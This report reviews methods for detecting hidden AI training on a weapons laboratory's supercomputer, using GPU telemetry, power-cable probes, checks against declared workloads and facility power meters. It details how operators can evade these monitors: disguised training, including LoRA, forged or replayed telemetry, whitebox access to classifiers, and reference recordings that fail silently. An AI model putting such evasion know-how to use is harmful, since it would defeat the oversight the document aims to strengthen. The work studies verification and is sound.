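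*Characterization and Identification of HPC Applications at Leadership Computing Facility* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest accuracy, using logs from Mira, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory that was retired in 2019. The study described each run with only seven figures, such as the share of time it spent communicating and how often it read from memory. On 127,585 runs from 2018, a classifier chose the right label 99.5% of the time.

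The labels, however, were the names of the 20 most common program files, plus "other", so the study shows that programs' behaviour matches their file names when users have no reason to lie about them. The researchers split the runs at random, so near-identical runs of the same job probably appeared in both the training and test data. Users could switch the logging off, and over the longer period from 2016 to 2019 it covered only about 22% of runs.

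### From naming programs to sorting behaviour

On the largest machines, later studies often sort jobs by behaviour without trying to name the program. Oak Ridge had unusually good data for this from Summit, its GPU supercomputer. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) uses readings taken from every node once a second throughout 2020. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues) uses the power data for 2021, with an algorithm that groups jobs with similar power curves. The algorithm produced 119 usable groups, which covered about 60,000 of some 200,000 jobs. The other 70%, which a monitor could not simply ignore, fitted no group or fell into groups that were too small or too mixed to use.

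A classifier covering all 119 groups assigned jobs correctly 86% of the time, but its accuracy fell over time. After training on nine months of data, it was 92% accurate over the next month and only 49% accurate over the next three months. Over the same three months, it was still 82% accurate at detecting when a job belonged to none of the known groups. Reference recordings at a weapons laboratory might become outdated just as quickly if its scientists kept changing their codes. The monitor would then need new recordings regularly, perhaps with renewed access to the code.

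High power draw is weak evidence of training, because machine-learning and aerodynamics jobs on Summit both fell mostly into the high-power, compute-intensive category. Karimi and colleagues averaged power over ten seconds, which would blur a training rhythm like Llama's 6.2-second step. The original readings, taken once per second, would give about six points per step and might preserve the rhythm.

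More recent data come from Perlmutter, NERSC's machine with Nvidia A100 GPUs. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, examined 75,703 jobs from March 2025 and checked which arithmetic circuits each had used:

| Circuits in use | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| FP64 only | 44% |
| FP64 and matrix units | 18% |
| Matrix units only | 6% |
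| FP32 (32-bit arithmetic) only | 6% |
| FP32 and matrix units | 4% |

These figures seem to give only weak support for using precision to tell simulation from AI, because a circuit could count as in use if it was active for little more than 0.5% of the time, far below KempnerPulse's 20% threshold. Memory speed rather than arithmetic limited 81% of the jobs, so many real simulations could fail the KempnerPulse test. Activity in the matrix units does not prove that a job is AI, because the A100's matrix units can also multiply in FP64.

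*Minos* (2026) finds that programs with similar performance counters on GPU clusters do not necessarily have similar power patterns. A monitor who can use only a power meter at a secret laboratory therefore could not assume that categories developed from chip counters at an open laboratory would hold for the power readings.

### Honest users and small jobs

The users in these studies mostly had no reason to disguise their programs, and Copos and Peisert explicitly exclude evasion. Peisert argued in 2010 that making one program imitate another would slow it down, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but he did not test this. A slowdown that large would deter a cryptocurrency miner, but a state might accept it if it had a large machine and the compute threshold it wanted to evade was low. Laboratory work has begun to test disguised programs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*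 (2026) includes 59 disguised training workloads.

Large AI jobs are also scarce in the field data. On Perlmutter, 85% of jobs used a single node with four GPUs, and none could run for more than 48 hours. A training run on thousands of chips would stand out there for its size alone, even if its operator split it into shorter jobs. Size would reveal less at a weapons laboratory, which buys its machine partly to run very large simulations.

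The evidence on weapons codes is indirect. The closest public programs simulate particles moving through matter, as neutrons do in a nuclear weapon. Whalen, Engle and colleagues included one, but ran it on only eight processors. Copos and Peisert dropped another because it finished in twelve seconds. *Taxonomist* recognised Kripke, Livermore's public stand-in for a particle-transport code. Weapons codes combine several kinds of physics in one program and would probably produce more varied readings than any of these.

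### What else a fingerprint reveals

Operators have more reason to refuse these methods as the methods improve, because a sensor that can recognise declared work from its power or traffic could also help a foreign government find out what that work is. Berkeley Lab, which offers a patented version of the power method for licensing, lists "signals intelligence" among its uses and "low risk of detection" among its advantages.

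An observer can also learn more from the readings than which program is running. Whalen, Engle and colleagues show two runs of a molecular simulation whose traffic differed because the molecules were arranged differently, so traffic may carry information about what is being simulated. On Mira, the same seven figures that identified programs also grouped runs by user. At a weapons laboratory, similar data might show when a particular team was busy.

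Recognising only the broad class of algorithm would reveal less, and a yes-or-no answer on whether the machine is training a large model would reveal even less. But the sensor would record the same detailed signal in each case, so protecting the operator's secrets would depend on who could see the raw readings.

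## Laboratory experiments: recognising training from chip readings

The users in the field studies mostly had nothing to hide, and few of them trained large models. In 2026, two pairs of researchers made their own recordings to test whether they could tell from a GPU's readings that it was training a model, and then tried to fool their own classifiers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' telemetry, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe on a chip's power cable.

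Both pairs could draw on earlier classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who had separated undisguised machine learning from other computing, and a 2019 project in which Gangwal and colleagues used hardware counters to find covert cryptocurrency mining. They also describe WAVE, a 2026 system that recognises families of AI inference with 87–93% accuracy from 24 detailed counters. WAVE reads them with a debugging tool that makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long to run. Supercomputer owners wouldn't accept that delay, and Rahman and Tajdari used only readings that don't slow the program.

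### Nine readings, once a second

Nvidia's NVML software library provides readings from the company's GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine values from it every second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory the program occupied, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the amounts of data going to and from the host computer. None of these values shows which arithmetic circuits are active, so this method, unlike KempnerPulse, cannot use numerical precision as a signal.

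They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

| Kind of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Non-AI work | 185 |

The method has four steps:

1. Cut each recording into windows of 30 seconds, with a new window starting every 15 seconds.
2. Calculate 166 numbers for each window. Some are simple averages and ranges. Others measure how closely the power curve matches itself after a shift of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, since a close match indicates a rhythm.
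3. Feed the numbers to a *random forest*, here a set of 400 decision trees. Each tree works through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the power varies by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines their answers into a probability that the chip is training.
4. Train the forest on four fifths of the runs, test it on the rest, and repeat until every run has been in the test set once.

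The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The forest's training data excluded the test runs but often included other runs of the same programs. A monitor at a weapons laboratory would encounter programs that were not in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a forest on all but one of the undisguised workloads and tested it on the one left out, accuracy averaged 97.6%. That is encouraging, but the average combines every kind of work, and most of the workloads were AI.

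The random forest needs data on how readings change over time because the level of a single reading can mislead. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of AI inference on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte of data it moved. About 35% of these inference configurations fell within the range typical of training.

A forest trained on eight of the nine GPU models was still at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth. Forests trained on only one model did less well. Those trained on one data-centre chip were more than 90% accurate on another, but those trained on a consumer chip were often less than 50% accurate on a data-centre chip. All nine models were made by Nvidia, so transfer to AMD chips like those in El Capitan remains untested.

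### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up changing magnetic fields, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. The coil needs no electrical contact and no software on the machine. It responds only to changes in the current, so it cannot measure the chip's total power draw. They took about 10 million readings a second, for five seconds at a time.

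Of the 930 traces, 680 came from 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. The other 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, each recorded ten times. A random forest first separated AI from non-AI work and then training from inference, using 30 features that mostly describe how the signal is spread across frequencies. It was 97% accurate on language models left out of its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

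In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) repeated the analysis on the same traces with slightly different features and 200,000 readings a second. He reached 91% accuracy, which is lower than the original result but far above guessing. Sensor speed seems to matter little, since Gargiulo and Kulp reached 95% with only 38,000 readings a second.

In these experiments, training was easy to recognise mainly because of the optimiser update, which inference doesn't have. During the forward and backward passes, the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many multiplications, so its arithmetic circuits stay busy and the current is fairly steady. During the update, it fetches each parameter and gradient, does a few operations and writes the result back. The arithmetic circuits spend most of this time waiting for memory, and the signal becomes quieter and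 shifts towards lower frequencies.

Gargiulo and Kulp made a separate test out of this dip. If L is the signal's lowest average strength over any 20 milliseconds of the trace, and M is its median strength over the whole trace, then

dip = 1 − L / M

A steady program scores close to 0. In the disguised runs that were hardest to recognise, the median dip was still about 0.68, meaning the signal fell to roughly a third of its usual strength. The test also requires more than half of the signal during the dip to be below 10 kilohertz, to avoid mistaking an idle chip for an update.

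A simulation might produce similar dips, because it also alternates between heavy arithmetic and waiting for memory or other chips. Gargiulo and Kulp chose a threshold that none of their non-AI traces crossed, but those traces came from programs that each repeated a single operation, which probably gave a steady signal. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, the test raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulate slower meters for whole facilities in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, and also warn that a non-AI program with a training-like cycle could trigger a detector.

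### How close the non-AI programs come to simulation

The monitor's false alarms at a weapons laboratory would depend on how the classifiers treat scientific programs, and both experiments included only a few.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI recordings | 185 runs | 250 traces |
| Closest to scientific computing | 65 runs, including fast Fourier transforms and n-body simulation | 30 traces: two Fourier transforms and a sparse matrix product |
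| Other non-AI work | Cryptocurrency mining, rendering and video, idle chips | Sorting, copying, random numbers, dense matrix products, an idle chip and others |
| Largest machine | 8 GPUs | 1 GPU |
| Published error rate | 3.06% of all non-training windows | 3% of all traces |

The choice of programs is sensible but limited. Fourier transforms split a signal into its frequencies, which makes them central to signal processing and spectral simulations. An n-body program simulates particles that attract or repel one another. A sparse matrix product is the main operation in solvers like the one in HPCG.

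Neither pair gives a separate error rate for scientific programs, but the other figures set rough limits. In the telemetry experiment, these programs make up 65 of the 537 non-training runs, or 12%. If they also supplied 12% of the windows, the overall false-alarm rate of 3.06% means that their own rate could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. It would be about 25% if every false alarm came from a scientific program.

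In the probe experiment, the forest mislabelled about 32 of the 930 traces. Even if all 32 were non-AI, the error rate for that class would be below 13%, and the forest might have confused some of them with inference, which a monitor looking for training could tolerate. But the three programs closest to simulation account for only 30 traces, so the overall accuracy doesn't rule out that the forest mislabelled all of them, though that is unlikely.

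All of these programs are far simpler than a weapons simulation, which may switch between several kinds of physics within each time interval. In a job spread over thousands of chips, each chip also often waits for slower ones. El Capitan has 5,760 times as many accelerators as the largest setup Rahman and Tajdari used, which was a single computer with eight GPUs. Their recordings therefore contain no traffic between computers.

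Chip readings from training also change with scale. Kimpson, Baker and Graham point out that a single card has no communication phase. In a cluster, thousands of accelerators pause together to exchange gradients, so the rhythm is much clearer. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which the power draw of training servers peaked at the same moment, so the owner could add only about 3% more servers without exceeding the power limit, compared with 21% for inference. Large simulations also synchronise their chips. Scale would therefore probably help a monitor tell training from inference, but might not help it tell training from simulation.

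### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the telemetry is genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explain that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. A weapons laboratory could record telemetry from a real simulation and send it to the monitor while the chips trained a model, and a better classifier would not help.

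To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari would add three protections to the hardware. The monitor would read the values through a path that the operator's software cannot alter. A key inside the chip would sign each reading with a fresh random number, so the operator could not replay old data. Attestation would show that the monitoring program was the approved one and not a copy that labels everything as permitted. According to the forum post *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, Nvidia's chips already offer attestation for other purposes, but their telemetry is unprotected and nothing obliges the company to change that. Even protected telemetry might not satisfy a monitor from a country that distrusts the chip's manufacturer.

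Genuine telemetry is also imprecise. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) puts the error in Nvidia GPUs' power readings at roughly 5% in either direction, and the readings also have timing errors. Rahman and Tajdari compared telemetry with a plug-in power meter on one desktop computer. The two agreed well for undisguised work, with the rest of the computer using about 70 to 80 watts. During some disguised runs, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts, which the chip's telemetry did not show.

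Monfared and colleagues tried an approach that doesn't require trusting the host or the GPU. The monitor sends the chip small puzzles, such as matrix multiplications, and times how long it takes to return the results. A chip that is busy with something else returns them late. The delay can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is working, but either a simulation or a training run could cause it. The laboratory would also have to let an outsider send programs into a classified machine, and it would probably refuse.

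A monitor's own probe doesn't depend on the operator's software. To change what it measures, the operator has to change the work or get physical access to the probe. The monitor would therefore need seals or other protection against tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp think it would probably also need a continuous presence on site. Rahman has also turned to outside sensors because software can forge telemetry. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes his plan to surround six consumer GPUs with microphones, a thermal camera, magnetic sensors and a Rogowski coil.

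Installing the probes would take some engineering. The H200 in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment is a plug-in card with its own power cable. Kimpson notes that even there, the coil misses the current the card draws through its slot. El Capitan's MI300A sits in a socket on a circuit board and has no such cable, so a monitor would have to measure elsewhere, perhaps at the supply to a whole board.

### Disguised training

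Rahman and Tajdari devised 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the forest after each round. The forest detected every run from families it had been trained on, and an average of 92.2% of runs from families it had not. The results for AI training disguised as a Fourier transform or as cryptocurrency mining are the most relevant to a weapons laboratory. A forest trained without any disguised runs detected only 18–27% of these runs, but one trained on other disguises detected 99.1%.

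In the last round, the evader could examine an earlier version of the classifier. Average detection was 87% for one family from that round and 43% for the other, the lowest of the 20 families. Rahman and Tajdari call such access a "disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload* replies that rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector, so nobody would have to steal it. A weapons laboratory would surely want to know what a foreign device on its machine does, so 87% and 43% are a better guide than the 98.2%.

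The 43% applies to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to an existing model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A state could use LoRA to adapt a model, but it is poorly suited to building one from scratch, so the 87% is more relevant to a forbidden run that creates a new model.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 680 more traces with four disguises. They tested the forest on each disguise in turn after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the AI training under three of the disguises. Under the other, which again used LoRA, it detected between 48% and 88%, and the test for dips raised this to at least 98%.

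In tests on four of the models, the disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At the laboratory with 10,000 H100s, losses of this size would stretch a run of 10^26 operations from 117 days to between 163 and 381 days. A run of 10^24 operations would still take only 39 to 91 hours, instead of 28.

### False alarms on 10,000 chips

Suppose that all 10,000 chips are running honest simulations, and that Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate applies to them. One check of every chip would give

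10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 flags

With a check every 30 seconds, the monitor would receive about 880,000 flags a day. It could ignore a chip until several checks in a row had flagged it, but whether this would help depends on why the errors occur.

| Flags in a row before an alarm | Chips flagged if errors are independent | Chips flagged if the classifier always misreads the same program |
|---|---|---|
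| 1 | 306 | 306 |
| 2 | 9 | 306 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 306 |

The middle column multiplies the error rate by itself (0.0306 × 0.0306 × 10,000 ≈ 9). In the last column, 3.06% of the chips run a program that looks the same at every check, so the classifier mislabels it as training each time.

The monitor could also count flagged chips across the machine. To complete 10^26 operations within a year, the laboratory would have to divert about 3,200 of its chips. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the monitor would then flag roughly 3,370 chips, including false alarms on the others. Without hidden training, it would nearly always flag between 250 and 360 if errors were independent, so a single check would be enough to tell the two cases apart.

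A large simulation job could upset this calculation because it may run the same program on every chip in the machine for days. If the classifier misclassifies that program, it could flag nearly all 10,000 chips at once and keep flagging them until the job ends; otherwise, it may flag none. The long-run average could still be 3.06%, but the false alarms would look like a real violation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham make a similar point about their facility meter. Their statistical guarantee assumes that false alarms are independent, but at a real site a persistent background could make them correlated over weeks.

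Kimpson found a persistent error when he tested Gargiulo and Kulp's method on his own recordings from an H200. Adding examples of disguised training to the classifier's training data caused it to flag every window of one honest workload, the stage of inference in which a language model reads its prompt. Requiring more flags in a row would not have cleared that workload. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4% of the same windows, but it completely missed one of three hidden training runs.

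Training the classifier on examples of the permitted work seems to reduce the problem. Kimpson also trained a classifier on recordings from the GPU he was monitoring, including recordings of simple non-AI programs, some with a deliberate rhythm. It raised no alarm during 57 minutes of similar non-AI work on another day. A monitor could likewise train a classifier on unclassified stand-ins for the weapons codes. If the stand-ins differed too much from the real programs, the laboratory would have to let the monitor record the secret simulations, either to train the classifier or as a reference for later comparison.

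## A laboratory test of checking work against its declaration

A classifier that recognises training has to learn from examples. The classifiers built by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp did worst on some disguises that their examples didn't include. A monitor that compares readings with a reference recording of the declared work, and flags anything that doesn't match, can be built without examples of training. Cheating should also be harder, because hidden training would have to resemble the particular program declared, whereas a classifier accepts anything that doesn't look like training.

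Scher and Thiergart proposed this check in 2024. Kimpson tested it in November 2026 and found no earlier experiment that had tried it with an off-chip sensor. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reverses the idea, using a detector that learns only from training runs and checks whether new readings resemble them.

### How the test worked

Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of supply current. The imagined operator controls all the software on the chip but cannot touch the coil. Every AI program used the same small language model, with 168 million parameters.

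The declared work was AI inference and idling, never a simulation. Inference has two stages. Arithmetic speed limits the first, in which the model reads a prompt, and memory speed limits the second, in which it generates text.

The check has four steps:

1. Cut the current into windows of five seconds and calculate 25 numbers for each. They describe the signal's rhythm and frequencies but ignore its overall strength.
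2. Fit a model called an *isolation forest* to 57 minutes of declared work. Each of its 500 trees divides the windows again and again at random values of randomly chosen numbers. A window unlike the others soon ends up alone.
3. Score another 28 minutes of declared work, recorded on a different day, and set the threshold so that 5% of those windows lie above it.
4. Score a new window every second. Start an alarm when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold, and end it after five in a row are below.

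If h is the average number of cuts that isolate a window, and c is the typical number for a sample of that size, then

score = 2^(−h/c)

A window scores 0.5 if the trees isolate it in the typical number of cuts. It scores above Kimpson's threshold of 0.629 if isolating it takes fewer than about two thirds as many cuts.

### What the check caught

Kimpson disguised training in five ways, including alternating it with inference, running both on the chip at once, and varying the timing of the training steps. The check flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, disguised or not.

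He also ran the check continuously over a full day of recordings. They contained 188 usable episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, but an alarm was already on when 47 began. A classifier that had learned from labelled examples on the same chip also detected all 188.

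The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none in the remaining 29 minutes, when the chip was generating text, but that is too short a test to rule out a true rate of about six false alarms an hour.

At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, the weapons laboratory with 10,000 chips would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. Most would be easy to ignore because few chips would be in alarm at once. On the idle chip, the check was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of the time, which corresponds to about ten of the laboratory's chips at any moment. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would occupy far more, about 3,200 chips for a year. But this comparison assumes that simulations give readings as steady as an idle chip's, and they probably don't.

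The margin between permitted and forbidden work was also thin. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training scored between 0.66 and 0.71. None of the disguises adapted to the detector, and Kimpson did not test the LoRA-based disguise that caused the earlier classifiers the most trouble.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means the chip ran something unlike the declared work, not necessarily training. The check was in alarm for 99.8% of the 57 minutes of non-AI work that Kimpson's classifier had not flagged. These alarms were correct, because nobody had declared that work. The score does not help distinguish such programs from training, because both scored in the same range. The check even flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates and so produced no trained model.

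A physicist trying out a new simulation at a weapons laboratory would therefore set off the same alarm as a forbidden training run. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous signs, including requests for clarification, focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

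If asked for clarification, the laboratory could easily say that it had changed its code, but the monitor would have no way to check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that even an AI developer may not want to reveal its true workload to clear up a false alarm. Nuclear inspectors have procedures for this kind of dispute, which the International Atomic Energy Agency defines in its safeguards glossary (IAEA 2022). They can carry out a *special inspection* when a state's explanations are inadequate. *Managed access* lets the state protect sensitive information during a visit, provided that inspectors can still resolve the question. But to resolve a question about a suspicious program, inspectors may need to see the code that the state wants to protect.

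The monitor could run fewer investigations by passing each alarm to a classifier and following up only if the undeclared work resembled training. In Kimpson's test, this would have cleared all the non-AI programs. However, someone hiding training would then need to fool only the classifier, and the monitor would lose the main advantage of checking work against a declaration.

### Failures with and without a warning

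A reference recording can be incomplete even when everyone is honest. In one of Kimpson's examples, an operator declares three kinds of work and the inspectors record only one. He tested the effect of such gaps by leaving some declared work out of the data for the model, the data for the threshold, or both.

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | 188 hidden training episodes | Declared idling |
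|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt reading, idling | Text generation, idling | All detected | One alarm in 8.35 hours |
| Text generation | Text generation | 164 began with an alarm already on | In alarm 99.97% of the time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idling | All missed | No alarm |

When both sets of data lacked idling, the check raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle. It was useless in that state, but a monitor would notice the problem and could record the missing work.

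When idling was missing only from the model's data, the check failed silently. The model gave idling high scores because it was unlike that data, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training then scored below the threshold and went undetected. The check also raised no alarm on declared work, so a monitor would have had no reason to suspect a fault. A reference made while training was secretly running can cause the same silent failure.

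A weapons laboratory would have far more kinds of work to record than Kimpson did, so it would have more chances to make such mistakes. Missing codes would often be obvious because they would set off alarms. But a mistake that raised the threshold could prevent those alarms too. In Kimpson's test, it did so for prompt reading, which was also missing from the model's data.

### Testing the check with known training

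The monitor can look for silent failures by having the chip run a known training job and seeing whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson's working check flagged every window of undisguised training, while the one that failed silently flagged 0.17% of them, so a single test job would have exposed the fault.

A faulty check may pass this test by flagging undisguised training but still miss training that runs alongside declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends test jobs that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would.

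A simple version of the test should be acceptable to a weapons laboratory, because the job can train a published model on public text. The laboratory's staff could examine the program and load it themselves, at a time the monitor chose at random. A more demanding version would have to mix training with a secret simulation, and the monitor could not confirm what the mixture contained. If the operator ran training alone instead, the check would seem more sensitive than it was.

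### Recording a secret code

The monitor must also know that no training runs while it makes the reference recording. This was easy in Kimpson's experiment because he ran the declared work himself. For AI, inspectors could check this with the temporary code access that Scher and Thiergart propose, but they would need access again for each new type of work that produces distinctive readings. At a weapons laboratory, the monitor would need a recording for every secret code, and inspectors could not read any of the codes.

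Watching the machine would not be a substitute, because inspectors standing beside a rack of chips cannot see which program is running. Nuclear material is easier to watch, since inspectors can follow a container of plutonium through a plant. The IAEA glossary describes continuous inspection, in which they keep track of the material by witnessing key operations and recording measurements. Kimpson compares the problem to warhead verification, where the hard part is showing that the warhead used as a template is genuine.

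Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to determine the expected readings without recording them on the operator's machine. The monitor could run the declared work on similar chips that it controls, but then the weapons code would have to leave the laboratory. The operator could instead calculate the expected readings from a description of the program. The code would then stay in the laboratory, but the monitor would have to trust a calculation whose inputs it could not see.

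Kimpson also raises the possibility of screening the recordings with a classifier trained elsewhere and rejecting any that look like training. The classifier he considered for this flagged all his honest prompt reading, and it might also flag simulations. The monitor would then have to decide whether the laboratory was cheating before the check began.

Establishing that the chip was running only the named code during each recording would be harder than finding the machine time. Suppose the laboratory has 20 codes, each with ten typical kinds of input, and the monitor records every combination in four sessions. At about 14 minutes per recording, the length of Kimpson's, the 800 recordings would take about 190 hours, or eight days. They would take longer if each had to cover a simulation that runs all day, but many could run side by side.

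Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might condense a program so that it takes fewer chip-hours but gives the same readings. Even with a genuine recording, a monitor that counted every hour with matching readings as declared work would credit the program with more computing time than it needed. Nobody has shown that such condensing works for simulations, or that it would free enough capacity for a large training run.

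### Codes and inputs that change

Readings can drift even when the program stays the same. One of Kimpson's checks used ten windows from about four minutes of text generation as its reference. It flagged 11% of the windows in the rest of that run and 29% of those from the same kind of work on other days. If flags at the higher rate were independent, an alarm rule requiring at least three flags in five consecutive windows would still give a false alarm for about 15% of five-window groups.

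Kimpson solved this by recording his full reference over several days, and it flagged only 0.6% of text generation on the test day. His recordings of text generation span only five days, though, whereas the classifier for Summit's jobs lost its accuracy over months.

Inputs may cause more trouble than time does. Scher and Thiergart propose recording AI services as they run on harmless data because they expect the readings to be much the same for any data. They also expect much AI computing to consist of a few kinds of inference. Both assumptions are weaker for scientific computing.

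The best public example is VASP, a materials-science code and the most common GPU program on Perlmutter. Oztop, Kulkarni and colleagues examined 32,322 VASP jobs that 128 users ran in one month (*A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction*, 2026). Average power per GPU was below 107 watts in a tenth of the jobs and above 220 watts in a twentieth. A reference recording of one typical VASP job might therefore match many others poorly.

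A chip's power draw also depends on the numbers in the calculation. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) reports a 159-watt difference on an A100 between FP64 multiplication of matrices of random numbers and of matrices of fixed ones. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also changed a GPU's power draw noticeably by altering the data but not the size of the matrices.

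Kimpson's check ignores the signal's strength, so a constant difference in power would not affect it. But a simulation's numbers change as it runs, for instance when a smooth flow becomes turbulent, and this could alter the signal's rhythm as well as its strength. Wright (2024), in *NERSC Update*, reports that the power applications draw on Perlmutter can vary considerably during a run and depends on the numerical inputs as well as the algorithm. He mentions the implications for iterative solvers, which repeat a calculation until the error is small enough. The number of repetitions depends on the problem, so the same code may produce a different rhythm for each new design.

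One response is to replace a single long reference with many short ones. Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *ShadowScope* to detect attacks on GPU programs. They consider a single reference for a whole program fragile because inputs, scheduling and other jobs on the chip all change the readings. Their system divides a program into segments and compares each with its own reference. Small marker functions show where each segment begins and ends, and can also pass on the size of its input so that the system picks the right reference. In controlled tests on two Nvidia GPUs, the system detected up to 100% of attacks, with false-alarm rates as low as 0%.

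ShadowScope protects an honest owner from outside attackers and relies on trustworthy counters inside the chip. A treaty monitor would need to adapt it to off-chip sensors and a dishonest owner. The monitor would also learn from the markers when each stage of a weapons simulation started and how large its input was, which the laboratory may consider secret.

Even without markers, the monitor would face a related choice between fitting one model to all the declared codes and keeping a separate reference for each. With a single model, like the one Kimpson fitted to his three kinds of work, the laboratory would not have to say which code was running. But covering dozens of codes with many inputs would widen the range of accepted readings. Kimpson's undeclared programs included dense matrix multiplication and programs with a deliberate rhythm, and they scored about as high as training. A model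 that had to accept similar programs might accept some training too, though Kimpson did not test this. Separate references would be stricter, but the laboratory would have to announce which code it was running and when.

Some codes will change too often to record. The laboratory could run these on a separate group of chips that is too small for a forbidden run and has no fast connection to the rest of the machine. With 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than three years, so annual inspections could support this exemption. A run of 10^24 operations would take only 12 days and could finish between inspections.

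## Simulations of a power meter on a whole facility

A weapons laboratory would probably accept a power meter on the building's electricity supply more readily than recordings of every secret program. The monitor could install the meter without entering the computer room or knowing which programs exist. The meter records only the building's total power draw over time. That total doesn't show what any one chip is doing, but a job that occupies most of the machine can dominate the total.

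Large training runs stand out because their chips pause together to exchange gradients. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly at each pause. Electricity companies have already noticed the resulting regular swings in power. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a swing that repeats at about 0.40 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in the records of Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Engineers first mistook it for a fault in the grid's stability.

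### Following a rhythm that wanders

In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a monitor could use this rhythm to detect training. They had no recordings from a large facility, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses simulated ones. In each simulated facility, one main job uses 90% of peak computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is inference at an honest facility and a large training run at a cheating one.

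The model of power draw during training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). In this model, power draw falls by about 30% during each pause. Training steps occur 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, a range based on reports of grid disturbances near 1 Hz.

A real run doesn't keep perfect time. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. The detector therefore follows the rhythm as it drifts, with a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves:

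1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the signal in 23 narrow frequency bands between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Let L be the natural logarithm of a band's strength divided by the median strength in that frame.
3. Find the best path through the frames, using one band per frame. The path gains L for each band it uses and loses one point for each band it moves up or down.
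4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score per frame exceeds a threshold that only 1% of honest recordings exceed.

In symbols, the score is

V = (1/36) × max [sum of L along the path − number of bands moved]

Suppose the strongest rhythm moves from 0.875 Hz in one frame to the neighbouring band, 0.9375 Hz, in the next. If L is now 1 in the old band and 4 in the new one, staying adds 1 point to the path's score and moving adds 4 − 1 = 3, so the path moves. Random noise rarely contains a long path on which such moves raise the score.

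The tracker detected at least 96% of training recordings when the operator did not try to hide the training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm wandered by 0.4 Hz.

The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second mixed the high and low phases of a one-second step and cut detection to 32%. Two readings a second is a modest requirement compared with the single-chip probe's 10 million.

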